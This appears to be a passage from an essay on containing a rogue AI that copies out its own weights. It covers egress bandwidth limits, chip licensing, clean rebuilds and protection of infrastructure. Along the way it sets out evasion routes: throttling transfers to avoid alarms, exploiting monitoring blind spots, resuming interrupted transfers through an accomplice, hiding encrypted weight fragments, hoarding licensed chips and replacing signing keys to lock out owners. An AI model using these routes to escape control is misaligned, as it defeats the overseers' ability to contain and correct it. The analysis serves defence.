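Suppose monitoring raises an alarm after three days on average, and the alarm is equally likely to sound at any moment. The chance that it is still silent after T days is e<sup>−T/3</sup>, so the chance of catching a transfer that lasts T days is

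P = 1 − e<sup>−T/3</sup>.

The compressed weights of a trillion-parameter model take 17 hours to copy out at 16 Mbit/s and 11.6 days at 1 Mbit/s. The formula gives a 21% chance of catching the first transfer and a 98% chance of catching the second. The transfer has to last 3 ln 100 ≈ 13.8 days for the chance of catching it to reach 99%. Each further tenfold cut in the chance of escape takes another 6.9 days.

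The constant rate overstates the chance of catching a quick theft because it treats an alarm as equally likely in the first hour and in any later one. In practice, a program may have to collect traffic records before an analyst reads them and a manager decides what to do. If those steps take at least two days and the average is still three, the chance of catching the 17-hour transfer falls from 21% to zero.

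A constant detection rate implies that the alarm will eventually sound if a theft is slow enough. But if there is a 5% chance that the AI has found a way of sending data that the monitoring never detects, the chance of catching the 11.6-day transfer falls from 98% to 93%, and slowing the line further cannot raise it above 95%.

The AI can also choose to use only part of the line. If it uses a tenth, the transfer takes ten times as long. If the daily chance of an alarm also falls tenfold, the AI is about as likely to be caught as before, but the chance may fall further because light traffic can be harder to notice. If the alarm rate falls with the square of the traffic, the average time to detection at 1 Mbit/s rises from three days to 300, while the transfer takes 116 days. The keepers then have only a 32% chance of catching the AI before the transfer finishes.

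One remedy is to delete the model before all its weights could be copied out. At 100 kbit/s, sending the compressed weights takes 116 days, so if the company deletes the model after 90 days, no complete copy can leave over that connection, even if nobody detects the attempt. This requires that the new model be more than a small change to the old one, and that the business can operate with such a slow connection.

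An alarm also has to lead to action. If keepers interrupt a transfer, find nothing wrong and reconnect, the AI can continue from where it stopped, because its accomplice still has the first part.

Some evidence suggests that AI is improving faster at attacking than at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation of an OpenAI model by the security company Irregular, reports that success at finding and exploiting flaws rose to 100%, from 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Success at evading detection barely changed, rising from 51% to 52%. This is encouraging for monitoring, but two models don't establish a trend, and an attacker that evades detection half the time is already a serious problem.

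Anthropic already uses egress limits, but mostly as an alarm.

### What a slower line is worth

The value of a limit depends on how often an AI would try to escape and what an escape would cost. The following inputs are illustrations, not estimates. Each year there is a 1% chance that an AI tries to copy itself out. If the keepers catch it, the local clean-up costs $1 billion. If they don't, the escape costs the world $3 trillion, about as much as an 88-day global Internet shutdown. The expected loss per year is then

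0.01 × [(1 − P) × $3 trillion + P × $1 billion].

| Line | Time to copy out | Caught in time | Expected loss a year | With a 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 17 minutes | 0.4% | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 16 Mbit/s | 17 hours | 21% | $24 billion | $24 billion |
| 1 Mbit/s | 11.6 days | 98% | $0.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 100 kbit/s | 116 days | Almost 100% | $0.01 billion | $1.5 billion |

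Narrowing the line from 16 Mbit/s to 1 Mbit/s saves $23 billion a year, or $22 billion if the blind spot exists, but the blind spot more than triples the remaining loss. In that case, narrowing the line below 1 Mbit/s achieves little, and the money would probably be better spent on a second, independent kind of monitoring.

A company that narrows its line loses sales, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. If it considers only its own costs, it will choose a wider line than the rest of the world would like.

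A limit may also encourage a company to run an AI it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. With these inputs and no blind spot, the 1 Mbit/s line would lose its benefit only if an escape attempt became 37 times as likely. That could happen if the company ran a superintelligence that was nearly certain to try to escape.

The calculation leaves out the harm an AI can do without copying itself, which an egress limit does little to reduce.

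### Chips that stop without a licence

If a copy does get out, it needs chips to run on. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a current licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows down until its operator gets a new licence.

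Chips that need a licence to keep running would make it easier to remove copies of an AI, because defenders would not have to find each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) explains why a chip should need permission to continue instead of waiting for an order to stop. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection, but withholding its licence still works.

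In that design, the chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each of which can disable the circuits around it. A block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and sends it to an authorizer, which returns a licence for that number. Each request uses a new number, so old licences can't be reused. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that licensing can work even on air-gapped machines, which have no outside network connection, because someone can carry the messages by hand.

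If the authorizer signs licences with an ordinary digital signature, the scheme depends on a hardness assumption. Designers could avoid this by storing a list of random passwords in each chip and giving the authorizer a copy. Weekly licences for ten years would need 520 passwords of 128 bits, which fit in about eight kilobytes. The chance of guessing one is about 1 in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, however intelligent the attacker is. Keeping both copies of the list secret would still depend on engineering.

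Licences that count operations have a loophole. A week's allowance at full speed lasts ten weeks at a tenth of the speed, and an idle chip never uses it up. An AI could therefore hoard licensed chips and wait. A reliable clock inside the chip would close the loophole, and resetting the allowance to zero whenever the power goes off would make hoarding harder.

Chips without licensing are a bigger gap. If licences covered 90% of the world's AI computing power, a rogue AI could still use the other 10%, and a small model could run on phones. Scher and Thiergart think licensing might be added to some existing AI chips through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, but that a government that wanted to remove it would very likely succeed. Security cameras and other ways of detecting tampering could help where inspectors have access to the building.

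Stronger protection has to be built into the hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that it takes time to develop such features without making leading chips too expensive or inefficient. Under the same proposal, a large training run could start only after every party to an agreement had approved it.

Licensed chips that can resist a determined owner are still only a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have a coalition of governments develop tamper-resistant controls, and would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips until those controls are ready. It would also forbid anyone to keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100s outside monitored buildings.

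That threshold is suitable for preventing large training runs, but it is too high for recovery. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1.28 terabytes, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. A rogue AI could run a full copy of itself on a group of chips that nobody was required to monitor.

Someone also has to decide when to stop issuing licences. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI work on demand, but they list what a suitable emergency plan would be among their open research questions.

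### Rebuilding from clean parts

To make a hospital's computers trustworthy again after removing an AI from them, defenders need parts that the AI never had a chance to alter. They can't rely on an infected machine's own checks, because the AI may control the program that reports whether the machine is clean.

Suppose the hospital has prepared for this. Staff switch off every server, disconnect the network and take a drive from a safe. A start-up program in permanent memory checks that the drive's operating system was signed with a key that has never been on a networked computer. Staff then load patient records from a backup that was offline during the attack, issue new passwords, and reconnect one department at a time.

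If the signing key and the backup are kept offline, the AI cannot sign a false operating system or corrupt the backed-up data. Verified software matters after the rebuild, because if the new system has the same flaw as the old one, a surviving copy of the AI can get back in within an hour.

Keeping programs separate from records would also reduce how much data the hospital loses. A recent backup might contain the AI, but if staff take every program from the signed drive and only records from the backup, the AI's code never runs unless a flaw lets a record act as a program. With a proof that the software reading the records has no such flaw, the hospital could use yesterday's backup instead of last month's. The proof would not reveal records that the AI had falsified. A wrong blood type looks like any other entry, so staff would have to compare the backup with older copies.

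The AI must also be unable to hide in the hardware. Disks and network cards run their own small programs, which can survive a disk wipe. If defenders can't check those programs, they have to replace the equipment.

Careful organizations already use offline backups and offline signing keys. Existing verified operating systems are much smaller than the software of a hospital, which also depends on many other programs. Most organizations therefore cannot yet do a complete clean rebuild, although the backup alone would save them a great deal of work.

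### When the limits protect the AI

Encryption protects whoever has the key, which may be the AI after an escape. The AI could scatter its weights over many computers and encrypt each piece with a different key. Every piece would look like random data and no two would be alike, so defenders couldn't search for a known pattern. If the AI used one-time pads and hid them elsewhere, defenders who found the pieces couldn't decrypt them, by the same theorem that keeps AIvan from reading Alice's message.

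The best opportunity to find the AI comes when it runs, because it has to decrypt its weights to work at a useful speed, and a large model uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues list monitoring power consumption as one way to find undeclared chips. This would not find pieces of the AI that are only in storage.

Hardened machines can lock out their owners in the same way. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can block access from the computer around them, so that an attacker who takes over the computer can't read the weights. If a rogue AI controls what the chip runs, this feature prevents the owner from inspecting the chip. A machine that accepts only signed software checks the signatures with a stored key. An AI that replaced this key with its own could keep installing updates while the owner's updates were blocked. A reset button inside the case would let the owner regain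 control, but it would also give control to any thief or persuaded technician who could reach it.

A slow outgoing line also slows down investigators. Sending out a terabyte of activity records at 1 Mbit/s would take 93 days, so the investigators would have to work inside the building.

Licensing adds a single point of failure. If the server that issues licences breaks down, every licensed chip eventually stops, including chips that run essential services or the defenders' own AI. An attacker who steals the server's key can license any chip indefinitely. Shorter licences stop a rogue AI sooner but give engineers less time to repair a broken server. With one-week licences, a rogue AI can keep a chip running for up to a week after the authorities act, and engineers have at most a week to make the repair. One-day licences would reduce both periods to a day.

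Threshold secret sharing can reduce both risks. Suppose any three of five servers can issue a licence together, and each has a 1% chance of failing. The chance that at least three fail at once is about one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single server. The same calculation applies if an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing each server. Both results assume the servers fail or are captured independently, which is unlikely if they all run the same software. Thiergart and colleagues address a similar risk in the links between buildings by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers.

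Chips now fail separately, but licensing would also make them depend on one another. Jackson cites Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good their safety devices. When one part of such a system fails, people have little time to understand the problem before it spreads. Governments may also object, since few would want to depend on chips that a foreign power could switch off.

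### Protecting what the AI would attack

RAND's hypothesis is mainly about protecting possible targets, such as a power grid or a waterworks. Protecting them makes recovery cheaper, since nobody has to rebuild a system that the AI failed to take over.

Some fixed limits work well when built into a system that might be attacked. A waterworks needs a one-way link that only lets data out, the reverse of the link a contained AI needs. The plant can then send its readings, but nobody outside can send commands to the pumps, so someone has to visit the plant to change a setting. The machinery can also be a limit. Software can't make the chlorine pump deliver a poisonous dose if the pump is too small to do so.

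Most infrastructure relies on ordinary network security instead. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that a capable AI may be able to defeat such security easily. Zero Energy was the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's design had passed a security review and that nobody had planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

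In the test reported in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost, $1 million would have paid for about 6,000 attacks, whereas Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope that layers of defence will make attacks expensive.

The test also had important limitations: AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the AI extra access at the start. A real security team might have stopped the AI, but only by acting quickly. If alarms took three days on average to go off, the fastest run would finish first 93% of the time.

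RAND suggested that many existing safeguards might be enough. Critics had already pointed to break-ins by human attackers, and this result supports them. The result is much weaker evidence against fixed limits, because a company network has to let its computers exchange data in both directions. The quality of the defences also matters. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although it later solved Zero Energy.

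This test strengthens the critics' point that repeated security evaluations could take too long. In April 2026 an AI completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time, and by December two models had completed its hardest simulation. The draft standard's target of 2028 or 2029 looks late by comparison. Engineers would still have to install fixed limits in time, but those limits need less re-evaluation once they are in place, since a pump that is too small stays too small however capable AI becomes.

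For now, the usual response to better attackers is to fix flaws faster. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately. A month earlier, the centre's head, Richard Horne, had described how quickly the work of patching was growing. Martin (2026) quotes him in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

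Patches can also cause failures. If each one had a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, independently of the others, an organization that installed 1,000 would have a 63% chance of at least one outage. In November 2026 a patch disrupted the NSA's internal network for classified communication. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of trouble after maintenance on PHP, a common programming language. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not restarted as expected after patching. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation.

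This outage shows that even an expert organization can lose an important network for days because of a change it made itself. A clean rebuild after an AI attack would change far more at once. Restarting can also expose bottlenecks that nobody notices in normal use. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency staggered its employees' arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the system.

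The outage doesn't show that AI was responsible or that the agency had rushed. Matishak reports that nobody had established whether an AI found the flaw, and the NSA described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance". Officials denied there had been a cyberattack, and a source said that classified national security work continued.

The critics' other objection is that protecting targets would require action from a great many organizations around the world. How serious this is depends on whether the harm falls in proportion to the share of targets protected. If 99% of the world's waterworks, serving 99% of its people, install effective protection, an AI can still attack the rest, but the possible harm falls by about 99%. But if 990 out of 1,000 laboratories that store dangerous viruses are secure, and a single release can start a pandemic, an AI still has ten places to try, and the danger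 may hardly fall. The critics worry most about this second kind of harm, for example an AI that kills 1% of humanity and threatens the rest.

Jackson offers a reason to expect some adoption of these limits without a worldwide agreement. A country's net gain from AI is the benefit minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a resilient country that adopts AI later could end up ahead of a less careful pioneer. This gives a city a good reason to protect its own water supply, because it benefits whatever other cities do. The incentive to secure virus laboratories is much weaker, because a country that secures all of its own can still suffer a pandemic that begins in another country's.
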